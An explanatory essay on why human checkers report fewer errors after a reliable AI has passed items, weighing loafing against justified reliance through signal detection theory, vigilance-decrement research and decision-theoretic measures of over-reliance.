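# Loafing or Justified Reliance: Why People Check Less Beside a Reliable AI

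## What less checking beside an AI can mean

In many workplaces, an AI inspects invoices, medical scans, program code or circuit boards, and a person then checks whatever it has passed. Beside a reliable AI, the checker often reports fewer errors than someone inspecting alone would, and may also spend less time looking. One explanation is loafing, in which the checker leaves the work to the AI. Another is that so few errors remain that carefully inspecting every item isn't worth the effort. Under ordinary conditions both explanations predict much the same behaviour, but they call for different remedies. The question has become more pressing by late 2026 because generative AI has moved people from supervising automated processes to evaluating work that an AI produced, as *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) notes.

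### A batch of 1,000 items

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 items, 100 are faulty. The AI catches 90 of these and raises no false alarms, meaning it never reports a correct item as faulty. The checker is left with 910 items, of which 10 are faulty, so the error rate has fallen from 10% to about 1.1%. The checker's penalty is 9 units for missing a faulty item and 1 unit for a false alarm. The checker is fairly good at telling faulty items from correct ones, with a d′ of 2. This measure comes from signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people pick out signals from noise.

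A drop in reports therefore proves little. A checker who finds eight in every ten faults would find 80 when working alone and 8 when working after the AI, with no change in skill, effort or attitude. All 900 correct items remain, so there are as many opportunities for false alarms as before. A manager who looked only at the number of faults found would see a 90% fall and might well suspect the checker of not paying attention.

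### Words that contain a verdict

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, define social loafing as lower individual effort on a task in a team than on the same task alone. Taken literally, this definition compares two amounts of effort without addressing how much effort the task warrants. The idea goes back to Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, who reported in 1913 that people pulling a rope together exert less force than the sum of their separate pulls. Bad timing could explain this. But Schimmel and Daniel, in *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*, recount that blindfolded participants in a study by Ingham and colleagues (1974) also pulled less hard when they wrongly believed others were pulling too, even though they had nobody to coordinate with. Schimmel and Daniel call the reduction a rational, though often unconscious, response to the sense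 that responsibility is spread across the group.

A teammate's pull on a rope leaves one's own pull as useful as before, because the forces add, whereas a second inspector can no longer find the faults that the first has removed. Cymek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. People in the second position, who saw that the first person worked almost without error, checked less often as time went on and missed more of the remaining defects than people who checked alone. Cymek and colleagues treat this as loafing and explain it partly by the small benefit that the second person's effort added. But if the benefit really was small, some reduction may have been right. To be a fair criticism, loafing needs a narrower sense: lower effort because others share the task, *beyond what the partner's reliability justifies*.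 Using the word in that sense does pass judgment, so it requires some evidence about the partner.

Economists call it free riding when someone enjoys a shared result but leaves others to produce it. People object to free riding because it is unfair to the group, though it may serve the free rider's own interests well.

Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than some stated standard requires, and so missing failures. People often use the word without stating the standard. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article from an aviation consultancy, cites Moray and Inagaki's (2000) objection that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for missed signals when poor system design may be at fault. It also reports that British rail investigators found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of the track-worker accidents and incidents, dating back to 2005, that they had classified,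 and raises the possibility that the category was a convenient label. Gemma Innes-Jones, whose 2012 paper the article discusses, prefers to ask whether a person failed to perceive a risk or perceived it correctly and accepted it. The distinction is useful for checkers too, because those who miss a risk need different help from those who accept it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency "to overly rely on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information". Because the definition includes "overly", diagnosing automation bias requires first deciding how much reliance would have been right. The same is true of over-reliance, which *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes as relying on language models beyond their warranted capabilities, by accepting incorrect outputs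 or delegating decisions inappropriately. Anyone with an answer key can count how often a person accepted a wrong output, but deciding whether the AI's capabilities warranted the person's policy of relying on it takes judgement. Much of the trouble in measuring over-reliance comes from treating the acceptance of a wrong output as proof of a bad policy.

Justified reliance, the rival explanation, means checking less because, given the evidence about the AI, further checking isn't worth the effort. This term is no more neutral than the others, since it implies that the person is right to check less.

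### Three questions

Discussions of reduced checking tend to confuse three questions: whether the checker's effort has fallen, whether it has fallen below what the best policy requires, and whom that policy is best for.

Whether someone is making less effort is a factual question, but it is hard to answer. The number of errors they find is a poor measure of effort, as the batch shows. Time spent looking is better, but people can be less attentive without spending less time. In the circuit-board experiment that Cymek and colleagues ran, people working after a robot uncovered nearly the whole board but still found fewer of the defects the robot had missed than people working alone did. A checker may also look as hard as ever but want stronger evidence before reporting anything. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend recording what people do to verify an answer, such as which sources they click on.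 They suggest that little verification combined with heavy reliance may signal over-reliance even when the usual scores look fine. These records are useful, but on their own they show only that somebody checked little, and whether that was too little depends on what more checking would have achieved.

Judging whether someone checks too little requires a best policy to compare them with. The natural candidate is the policy with the lowest expected total loss, counting misses, false alarms and the effort of looking. Engineers faced this problem well before current AI. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated how often operators in a flight simulation should look at an automated task while they had other tasks to do. By that standard, participants with constantly reliable automation monitored inefficiently. But their monitoring became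 more efficient over time, which does not fit the view that complacency caused the poor performance. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Operators who check the automated task less may be putting their attention to better use on those other tasks.

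Which policy is "best" also depends on whether we judge it by the AI's true error rate or by the evidence the checker had. A checker who has seen the AI make no mistakes in a thousand fair trials may reasonably relax, even if the AI is about to fail. The policy is then too lax for the true error rate, but it may be sound given the checker's evidence, which is what matters for justified reliance.

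### Why accepted mistakes are a poor measure

Most experiments count how often people rely on the AI wrongly or rightly, rather than computing a best policy. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance. Ten used what they call the traditional view, on which a person over-relies whenever they follow incorrect advice and under-relies whenever they fail to follow correct advice. Another ten used a scheme from Schemmer and colleagues (2023), which looks at cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's advice and records whether the person changed their answer and whether they should have. The newer scheme is an improvement because it separates following the AI from happening to agree with it, but it suits a second checker badly because it needs a first answer. Twenty of the 22 studies had people answer before they saw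 the AI's advice, whereas a checker who receives items that the AI has already passed never gives a first answer.

Both schemes take zero mistakes as the ideal. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, states that the optimal rates of over-reliance and under-reliance are both 0%. The AI misled its teams in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out correct, and the teams missed 3.9% of the opportunities for the AI to help them. The paper adds that reaching zero would take well-calibrated AI and discerning users. This condition matters because someone who cannot tell good advice from bad can bring over-reliance down to zero only by rejecting the AI in every disagreement, which drives under-reliance up to 100%. Raees and Papangelis even say that users who accept every suggestion from a highly accurate system, and perform better for it, are merely complying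 rather than relying appropriately. That makes sense if the aim is to measure discernment, but it is hard to defend as a judgement on the users' policy unless they had a practical way of doing better.

If the checker accepts all 910 items in the batch without inspection, all ten of the AI's misses get through, causing a loss of 90 units. The over-reliance rate is then 100%, whether or not accepting everything is a good policy. If properly inspecting one item takes 0.2 units of effort, inspecting everything would take 182 units, about twice the loss that even a perfect inspector could prevent, so accepting everything is better than inspecting everything. If inspecting an item takes only 0.01 units, inspecting everything would take about 9. A checker who caught four faults would prevent a loss of 36 units and come out ahead as long as they raised fewer than 27 false alarms, so accepting everything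 would be a poor policy.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, noticed that counting errors can even mislead researchers about whether people follow an AI too much or too little. When a person with AI advice does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, the natural reading is that they followed the AI too little. But researchers who counted the errors in such experiments found that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which the usual definition scores as following the AI too much.

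Their remedy is to compare the person with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. The reliance level is the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own, and a person over-relies only if their level is higher than the rational one. Guo and colleagues then split the person's shortfall into two parts. Suppose the rational decision-maker would score 92 points, the best possible score at the person's actual reliance level is 91, and the person scores 86. One point is *reliance loss*, from following the AI too often or too rarely. The other five are *discrimination loss*, from following it on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gain that a rational decision-maker gets from combining human and AI, which puts different experiments on one scale. Accepting an AI's mistake no longer counts against a person by itself,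 which seems right. But the framework leaves out the effort of checking. It assumes that the person has already formed their own prediction, so it can't be used to judge whether forming one was worth the effort, which is most of the problem for a checker with 910 items.

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates users who can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer, or verify it, and subtracts the burden of verifying from their benefit. The paper measures users' *regret*, the expected benefit they lose compared with an oracle that knows the true odds and picks the best of the three actions. If the AI is right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%, and accepting its answers unchecked is the best action available, then users who always do so have zero regret. Their expected over-reliance, with a partly right answer counted as half an error,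 is still 0.1 × ½ + 0.1 × 1 = 0.15, and no improvement in their policy would remove it because they already take the best action.

The two measures can also rank situations in opposite orders. On hard tasks, Biswas's simulated users had an over-reliance score of 0.280 with a poor AI and 0.119 with a good one, but their regret was 0.167 with the poor AI and 0.441 with the good one. They accepted more bad answers from the poor AI but lost less by doing so, because their own answers would have been bad too. The sizes of these simulated results depend on the settings Biswas chose, but the arithmetic behind the 0.15 does not. One limitation of regret is that the oracle knows the true odds, so a user with honest but misleading evidence can show regret without having reasoned badly.

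Even a worker who checks as well as possible will miss some faults. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who searches an AI's draft for a possible fault that would take five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if it escaped. The longer the worker searches without finding a fault, the less likely another minute is to reveal one. A worker who knows the AI's error rate and minimises total expected time stops once the chance that the draft still contains a fault is about 0.85%, whether the AI errs in 2% of drafts or in 20%. A worker who believes the AI errs ten times less often than it does will let through up to ten times as many faults. Both workers accept some of the AI's mistakes, so an observer has to know the stakes and the error rate before calling either one careless.

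Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by outcomes rather than outputs, partly because many uses of language models have no answer key. Over-reliance would then mean relying on the model and failing to get the result one wanted. That may be the only practical approach for advice or planning, but it has the same problem as before, that a sound decision can turn out badly. Their survey of the AI Incident Database has a similar weakness as evidence about policy. They had three language models label 1,339 incidents according to whether people had relied on an AI "without adequate verification, supervision, or critical evaluation". The database does not record the unchecked outputs that caused no trouble, and without those it is hard to say how much verification would have been adequate.

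### Best for whom?

Lijo applies the same reasoning to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task that looked ordinary but that the AI handled badly. Consultants with the AI finished faster than those without it and were wrong more often. This could happen if they trusted the AI too much, or if they judged it accurately but had little to lose from a wrong answer. Lijo concludes that the published data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

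When people have little to lose, checking less may be best for them but bad for whoever uses their work. Suppose that in the batch each look takes the checker 0.01 units of effort, and a customer bears the 9-unit loss from each missed error. Skipping the whole inspection saves the checker about 9 units and exposes the customer to a loss of 90. The checker is then making less effort than would be best for the two of them together, but no less than is best for a checker who isn't held responsible for any misses.

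## Separating the ability to detect errors from the readiness to report them

A checker who starts reporting fewer errors may have become worse at telling faulty items from correct ones, or may tell them apart as well as before but want to be surer before reporting an error. Signal detection theory measures the ability to detect errors separately from the readiness to report them. It applies to any task in which people sort items into two kinds. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list industrial inspection, medical diagnosis, lie detection and jury decisions among its uses.

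### Evidence and a cut-off

Each item looks more or less wrong to the checker, and the theory represents this impression as a single number, called the evidence. The evidence for each kind of item, correct or faulty, follows a bell-shaped distribution. The two distributions overlap because some correct items look odd and some faulty ones look fine.

We can set the evidence scale so that correct items have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. If faulty items have an average of 2 and the same spread, the averages are two standard deviations apart, so d′ is 2. The checker chooses a cut-off and reports every item whose evidence exceeds it. Reporting a faulty item is a hit, and failing to report it is a miss. Reporting a correct item is a false alarm, and leaving it alone is a correct rejection. The hit rate H is the share of faulty items reported, and the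 false-alarm rate F is the share of correct items reported. The miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F, so H and F describe the performance completely.

Moving the cut-off for reporting a fault raises or lowers the hit rate and the false-alarm rate together. To catch more faults with fewer false alarms, the checker needs less overlap between the distributions of evidence for faulty and correct outputs.

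Researchers can't observe the evidence in a checker's head, so they work backwards from H and F with a function called z, which turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A share p of the curve lies below the point that is z(p) standard deviations above the average. Half of the curve lies below the average, so z(0.5) = 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the average, so z(0.84) is about 1. By symmetry, z(0.16) is about −1, which means one standard deviation below the average.

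If the cut-off is at k, then z(F) = −k, because correct items have an average of 0. Faulty items have an average of d′, so z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting the first from the second removes k:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The criterion c is the distance from the cut-off to the midpoint between the two averages, k − d′/2. In terms of the two rates this is

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A checker with a c of zero favours neither answer, one with a positive c is strict and reports errors less often, and one with a negative c is lenient and reports them more often.

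Stanislaw and Todorov give an example with a hit rate of 93.32% and a false-alarm rate of 30.85%, which correspond to z values of 1.5 and −0.5. So d′ = 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2, and c = −½(1.5 − 0.5) = −0.5. This person is lenient because their cut-off is half a standard deviation below the midpoint.

### Two checkers who catch 44% of the errors

The table compares that lenient person with two others who each catch 44% of the faults. The last two columns apply their rates to the 910 items that the AI passed in the earlier example, 10 of which were faulty.

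| Checker | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.50 | 9.3 | 278 |
| Strict | 44% | 1.6% | 2.0 | 1.15 | 4.4 | 14 |
| Less able | 44% | 16% | 0.84 | 0.57 | 4.4 | 144 |

The strict checker and the less able checker both have a z(H) of −0.15. The strict checker's z(F) is −2.14, so d′ is −0.15 + 2.14, or about 2. The less able checker's z(F) is −0.99, so d′ is only 0.84. The strict checker is as able as the lenient one but demands more evidence. Someone who saw only the hit rates would miss this and think the strict and less able checkers equally good, and the lenient checker far better than either.

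The difference matters in practice because training in how to recognise faults might help the less able checker but would not address the strict one's high criterion, which may even be right when errors are rare. Stanislaw and Todorov report that quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion has changed, and that remedies for a changed criterion would fail if the cause were a drop in sensitivity. They also report that radiologists in the 1940s were disturbed to learn that colleagues classified the same X-ray differently. The classifications differed partly because the radiologists were using different criteria.

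False alarms help distinguish the two causes. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) explains that a loss of sensitivity lowers hits and raises false alarms, whereas a stricter criterion lowers both. This rule assumes that the cut-off keeps its place relative to the midpoint, which it may not. Suppose a checker with a cut-off at 1 starts glancing at items too quickly to see what is wrong with the faulty ones, while the correct ones look the same as before. If d′ falls from 2 to 1, the hit rate drops from 84% to 50% and the false-alarm rate stays at 16%. Because the midpoint has moved, c rises from 0 to 0.5, although the checker still demands the same amount of evidence. A rise in c alongside a fall in d′ is therefore weak evidence that a checker has decided to be stricter.

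### How real data mislead

The formulas work perfectly on invented rates. Real checkers raise few false alarms and meet few errors, and both facts cause trouble.

A hypothetical checker with a true d′ of 3 inspects 100 correct items and some faulty ones in each of two sessions. The checker becomes stricter between sessions, and the hit rate falls from 50% to 30%. The true false-alarm rate falls from 0.13% to 0.02%, but with only 100 correct items, the checker will probably raise no false alarms in either session. d′ then has no usable value, because z(0) is minus infinity. The most common remedy, according to Stanislaw and Todorov, is to replace a rate of zero with half an item, here 0.5/100. With that correction, the computed d′ falls from 2.58 to 2.05, although the checker's ability hasn't changed. The computed c rises by only 0.26, half of the true shift.

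Some researchers avoid the correction by using A′, another measure of sensitivity, which normally runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect performance. But A′ has a worse version of the same weakness. When there are no false alarms, its formula reduces to 0.75 + H/4, where H is the hit rate, so any fall in hits, whatever its cause, will look like lost sensitivity.

When a batch contains few errors, measured sensitivity depends a good deal on luck. The strict checker in the table catches 4.4 of the 10 faults on average, but catches anywhere from three to six in about four batches out of five. With a false-alarm rate of 1.6%, three catches give a d′ of 1.6 and six give 2.4. Comparing one batch done alone with one done after the AI could easily show a large change in sensitivity where there was none.

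Testing more people reduces the effect of chance but not any bias from the correction. Such bias is a particular problem in studies of checkers working after an AI, because the AI changes the number of faults they see. A checker who catches all 100 faults when working alone gets a corrected hit rate of 99.5%, while a checker who catches all 10 faults left by the AI gets 95%. If their false-alarm rates are the same, the second checker's computed d′ is 0.93 lower, although neither missed a fault.

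Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, measured such distortions by simulating observers with a known d′. With 100 trials, a true d′ of 1 and a very lenient criterion, the half-item correction gave an average estimate of only 0.56. Another rule, which adds half a case to each of the four outcome counts whether or not any is zero, was usually less biased and always underestimated d′. Under both rules the bias grew as the criterion moved away from neutral in either direction, so a change of criterion can alter the estimated d′ even when researchers apply the same correction throughout.

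The formula for d′ also assumes that the two distributions are equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov consider this assumption particularly doubtful, and in checking it is doubtful because some faults are glaring and others barely visible. Suppose faulty items have an average of 2 but a standard deviation of 1.5. With the cut-off at 1, the checker catches 75% of them and raises false alarms on 16% of correct items, which gives a d′ of 1.67. If the checker moves the cut-off to 2, the rates become 50% and 2.3%, and d′ rises to 2. The stricter criterion looks like greater skill and could hide a real loss of skill. If faulty items instead vary less than correct ones, with a standard deviation of two thirds, moving the cut-off from 1 to 2 makes d′ appear to fall from 2.5 to 2.

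One way to test this assumption is to ask checkers how confident they are that each item is faulty. Each step on the confidence scale then serves as a separate cut-off with its own hit and false-alarm rates. If a graph of z(H) against z(F) is a straight line with a slope of 1, the spreads are equal. Hautus recommends ratings because they also make rates of exactly zero or one less common.

### Not looking at all

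So far we have assumed that the checker looks at every item. During a lapse, the checker isn't paying attention, so the answer doesn't depend on what is on the screen. Suppose an otherwise unbiased checker with a d′ of 2 lapses on one item in five and reports no errors on those items. The hit rate falls from 84% to 67% and the false-alarm rate from 16% to 13%. These rates give a d′ of 1.59 and a c of 0.35. The checker seems to have become less able to detect errors and less willing to report them, though neither is true of the items they looked at. A checker who deliberately skips every fifth item because the AI has passed it would produce the same figures.

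Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, point out that no formula can fix this. A hit rate and a false-alarm rate are only two numbers, so they can't determine four unknowns: sensitivity, criterion, how often the person lapses, and how often the person guesses "error" during a lapse. Researchers can get the extra data they need by varying how obvious the faults are. In the hypothetical checker below, slight, medium and gross faults lie 1, 2 and 4 standard deviations above the correct items, and the cut-off starts at 1. The cells show the share of each kind of item that the checker reports.

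| What changes | Correct items | Slight faults | Medium faults | Gross faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% | 50% | 84% | over 99% |
| Cut-off rises to 1.5 | 7% | 31% | 69% | 99% |
| Evidence becomes twice as noisy | 31% | 50% | 69% | 93% |
| Checker lapses on 20% of items | 13% | 40% | 67% | 80% |

An experiment with only medium faults would find nearly the same drop in hits whether the cause was a change of criterion, a loss of sensitivity, or lapses. Gross faults reveal the lapses, because a checker who is looking hardly ever misses them. A psychometric curve plots the share of faults reported against their size. A change of criterion shifts the curve sideways, a loss of sensitivity makes it less steep, and lapses lower its upper end.

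### Why people miss more during a long watch

These measurement problems underlie a long dispute in research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events. In 1948 Norman Mackworth found that people watching a clock hand for occasional irregular movements noticed fewer of them over time. Researchers have since found this decline in hundreds of experiments, and for decades many attributed it to a loss of sensitivity. A popular explanation is that sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource faster than the person can restore it. The main support came from a 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies by See and colleagues, which found a substantial loss of sensitivity.

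Thomson, Besner and Smilek challenged this view in 2016. They argued that people in vigilance experiments raise so few false alarms that a stricter criterion can look like lost sensitivity. *Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?* (Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues, 2018) describes and repeats the experiment by Thomson and colleagues. People watched words flash up on a screen, one every 1.3 seconds for about 12 minutes, and responded only to names of four-legged animals. Ten words in every hundred were such names. In the standard version, the other 90 were words like "apple" and "phone", which few people would mistake for an animal. In a second version, ten of those 90 were lures such as "lobster" and "canary", which drew enough false alarms to show whether the rate fell during the task.

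Hits and false alarms both fell over time in the 2016 experiment. A′ also fell when Thomson and his co-authors computed it in the usual way, normally a sign of lost sensitivity. But when they counted only the false alarms on lures, they found no loss of sensitivity, and people had become stricter about what they reported.

Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, objected that adding lures to neutral words and targets creates three distributions of evidence instead of two, and so three possible measures of sensitivity and two possible cut-offs. They also argued that a lack of false alarms distorts measures of the criterion as much as measures of sensitivity, so it can't be a reason to accept only the criterion shift. The second point seems right, and it counts against confident claims on both sides. The first is less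 damaging, because people had only one decision to make about each word, whether to respond, and comparing their responses to lures and targets is a fair way to test whether they could still tell the two apart.

The same five researchers, reporting as Claypoole and colleagues, then ran the task in a laboratory with 130 students. False alarms declined, and so did hits overall, though hits partly recovered after the third of five periods in the version with lures. Sensitivity rose over time on both d′ and A′, and the criterion c became stricter. Claypoole and colleagues stress that conclusions can depend on the choice of index, since A′ had fallen in the original study. Still, a team that had defended the sensitivity account found no loss of sensitivity on this task. Fraulini and colleagues had already questioned whether such a short test, based on word meanings, was fair, because most of the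 evidence for sensitivity losses comes from perceptual tasks.

Psychometric curves allowed a more direct test. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared the first and last blocks of a visual task in 99 young adults and found evidence for all three causes: a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more frequent lapses. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez replied in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, reanalysing data from 553 people on a different task. Criterion and lapse rate changed but sensitivity did not. They suggested that people in the 2021 experiment had to remember a standard for comparison and that their memory of it may have faded. Measured sensitivity would then fall even if their eyesight and attention to the screen were as good as before.

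*Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* describes an attempt to produce a sensitivity loss on purpose. In the task, 356 people had to report when two small marks were unusually far apart. Moving visual noise around the marks and a rate of 40 trials a minute ought to have strained their attention. The data gave decisive evidence for a stricter criterion, more lapses and fewer positive guesses, and decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. A reanalysis also traced the apparent sensitivity loss in an earlier study to a badly specified model. In a preregistered replication, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023) likewise attributed most of the decline to the criterion and lapses.

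The evidence now favours criterion shifts and lapses as the usual causes, at least in short tasks. It doesn't rule out losses of sensitivity in longer or more demanding tasks. Some of the older studies that found such losses had too few false alarms, but that isn't a reason to dismiss them all.

The experiment by Gyles and colleagues comes closer to office work. They showed 180 people four three-digit readings at a time and asked whether the readings, taken together, came from normal or malicious network activity. One trial in five was malicious. Over 12 minutes, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate each changed by only about one percentage point. But in the fitted model, the estimated lapse rate rose from 5% to 7%, and people became less likely to guess "malicious" during a lapse. The criterion stayed the same, but people got better at judging the average of the readings, which partly offset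 the lapses.

Some of the lapses the model counts as inattention may be another kind of mistake. The model estimated that people in the inattentive state reported malicious activity 70% of the time at first and 56% at the end, which is a strange way to guess when only 20% of trials are malicious. The result still shows that steady hit and false-alarm rates are poor evidence of steady attention.

In these experiments, people watched without a partner, and researchers tracked change over time. A person checking after an AI has a reason to require more evidence before reporting an error, starting with the first item, because the AI has already removed most of the errors.

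## How an AI's verdict should change the threshold for reporting an error

Signal detection theory lets us calculate how much more evidence a checker should demand once an AI has passed an item.

### When a report pays

A checker who has looked at an item can report it and risk a false alarm, or leave it and risk a miss. Reporting has the lower expected cost when

P(faulty) × cost of a miss > P(correct) × cost of a false alarm

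Both probabilities here take account of what the checker has just seen. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the item is faulty after looking are the odds before looking multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier that evidence is from a faulty item than from a correct one. Reporting therefore pays when the likelihood ratio exceeds

β = [P(correct) / P(faulty)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

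where the probabilities are now the ones that held before the checker looked.

In the batch of 1,000 items, a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. A checker working alone faces 900 correct items and 100 faulty ones, so the threshold β is 9 × 1/9 = 1. After the AI has passed an item, the odds that it is correct are 900 to 10, and β rises to 90 × 1/9 = 10. The checker should then report the item only if what they see is at least ten times as likely to come from a faulty item as from a correct one.

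To turn β into a criterion, we need to know how the likelihood ratio changes along the evidence scale. With two equally wide bell curves it equals 1 at the midpoint, and its natural logarithm rises by d′ for each standard deviation above that. It reaches β at a distance of

c = ln β / d′

For a checker with a d′ of 2, c should rise from 0 to 2.30/2 = 1.15. This lowers the hit rate from 84% to 44% and the false-alarm rate from 16% to 1.6%, while d′ stays at 2. The strict checker in the earlier table has these same rates, and so is using the evidence correctly despite catching fewer than half of the remaining faults.

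A checker who kept the old criterion would catch 8.4 of the 10 faults instead of 4.4, but would raise 143 false alarms instead of 14. The total loss would be 157 units, compared with 65 under the new criterion and 90 if the checker reported nothing.

The right shift also depends on the checker's ability. The table gives the best policy for three people who face the same costs.

| Checker's d′ | Best hit rate alone | Best hit rate after the AI | Best c after the AI | Best false-alarm rate after the AI |
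|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 4% | 2.30 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 84% | 44% | 1.15 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 93% | 77% | 0.77 | 1.2% |

The least able of the three seldom has evidence strong enough to outweigh odds of 90 to 1, so they should report almost nothing, even though this would look like complete neglect to a manager.

Costs affect where the criterion should be, but not how far the AI's pass should move it. The AI passes all of the correct items and a tenth of the faulty ones, so its pass multiplies the odds that an item is correct by ten, whatever a miss costs. If a miss cost 90 units instead of 9, the pass would raise β from 0.1 to 1 and c from −1.15 to 0, the same shift of 1.15. The hit rate at the best criterion would then fall only from 98% to 84%. An observer can work out how much stricter the checker should become from the AI's error rates and the checker's d′, without knowing the checker's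 costs.

This calculation assumes that the faults the AI misses are as easy for the checker to see as the ones it catches. If the AI's errors are concentrated in one type of fault that people also find hard, the checker's d′ on the passed items will be lower than before. The calculation also assumes the checker has already examined the item, so it gives the best use of the evidence collected but does not determine whether that evidence was worth collecting.

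### Two criteria, one for each verdict

In many jobs the checker sees both the items the AI has reported and those it has passed. In Robinson and Sorkin's contingent criterion model, published in 1985, the checker sees the AI's verdict before examining the item. The checker then requires less evidence to report an error if the AI reported one than if it did not. In the batch, the AI never raises a false alarm, so β after "error" is zero and the checker should agree with every error the AI reports.

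A more typical aid makes both kinds of mistake. Suppose half of the items are faulty, both kinds of mistake are equally serious, and the aid is right 93% of the time on faulty and correct items alike. Then β is 0.07/0.93, or about 1/13, after a verdict of "error" and about 13 after "no error". A checker with a d′ of 2.2 should set c at about −1.2 after "error" and +1.2 after "no error".

*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a technical supplement that assumes equal costs, shows how to work out the performance of the pair. The overall hit rate is a mixture of the checker's hit rates under the two criteria, weighted by how often the aid catches or misses a fault:

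H = Φ(d′/2 − c₁) × H(aid) + Φ(d′/2 − c₂) × [1 − H(aid)]

Here c₁ is the criterion after "error", c₂ is the criterion after "no error", and Φ reverses z, turning a position on the bell curve back into a share. In this example the checker catches 99% of the faults the aid reported and 46% of those it missed, or 95% overall. The false-alarm rate is just under 5%. The pair's d′ is about 3.4, better than the checker alone at 2.2 or the aid alone at 3, even though the checker lets through more than half of the aid's misses.

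### How people compare with the best policy

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, tested whether people reach this standard. In three experiments, 113 people judged whether speckled images were mostly orange or mostly blue. On average, 52% of the dots in an image were the more common colour. People judged the images both alone and with an aid that had a d′ of 3 and was right 93% of the time. The instructions included the 93% figure, and people learned after every image whether they had been correct.

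Bartlett and McCarley compared people's results with those of several strategies, including the contingent criterion. The best possible strategy is optimal weighting, in which the aid shares the strength of its evidence, not just a verdict, and the person averages it with their own, giving more weight to the more sensitive party. If the two make independent errors, the pair's d′ is √(d′₁² + d′₂²). A much simpler strategy is to let the better party decide everything. In probability matching, the person settles each disagreement at random, with a 93% chance of siding with the aid, to match the aid's 93% accuracy. In the coin-flip strategy, that chance is 50%.

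The middle column of the table shows the d′ each strategy would give a person whose d′ alone is 2.2, close to what participants managed without the AI. The last column compares people's measured d′ with the prediction, averaged over the three experiments.

| Strategy | Predicted d′ of the pair | People's d′ relative to prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | 3.7 | −1.00 |
| Best contingent criterion | 3.4 | −0.69 |
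| Report if either party would | 3.2 | −0.46 |
| Better party decides | 3.0 | −0.29 |
| Probability matching | 2.9 | −0.11 |
| Coin flip | 2.5 | +0.27 |

The aid helped, raising d′ by 0.54 on average, but people would have done better by copying it every time and ignoring the images.

In a fitted contingent criterion model, people set their criterion c at −0.54 after one verdict and +0.60 after the other, when the best values were −1.19 and +1.19. They moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. By c = ln β / d′, these are roughly the values we would expect from someone who thought the aid was right 78% of the time. Misinformation can't easily explain this, since people had been told the aid's true accuracy and had 50 practice trials with it, with feedback, before the 100 that counted.

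Participants in two of the experiments also saw a number showing how strong the aid's evidence was. They did no better than those who saw only the verdict. Difficulty in finding the right weights is unlikely to explain this, because averaging their own judgments and the aid's equally would have come within about 0.1 of the optimal d′. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that people may have ignored the number to avoid the effort of reading and remembering it. In the third experiment, participants gained or lost five points on each image, but this made no clear difference either.

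Anyone who tends to agree with the aid, for any reason, will show a criterion that moves towards its verdict, so such a shift doesn't prove that people were weighing evidence as Robinson and Sorkin describe. In Bartlett and McCarley's data, a model in which people deferred to the aid at random fitted as well as one in which they shifted their criterion too little. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the criterion model, partly because the random model had to assume that people's rates of deferring were spread evenly from never to always. An experiment could distinguish the two by varying how obvious the correct answer is. Someone who shifts a criterion will overrule the aid mainly when their own evidence is strong, whereas someone who defers at random will overrule it equally often whether that evidence is weak or strong.

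People also fall further short of optimal use as the aid improves. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2020) compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. People used the 60% aid almost optimally and the better ones very inefficiently.

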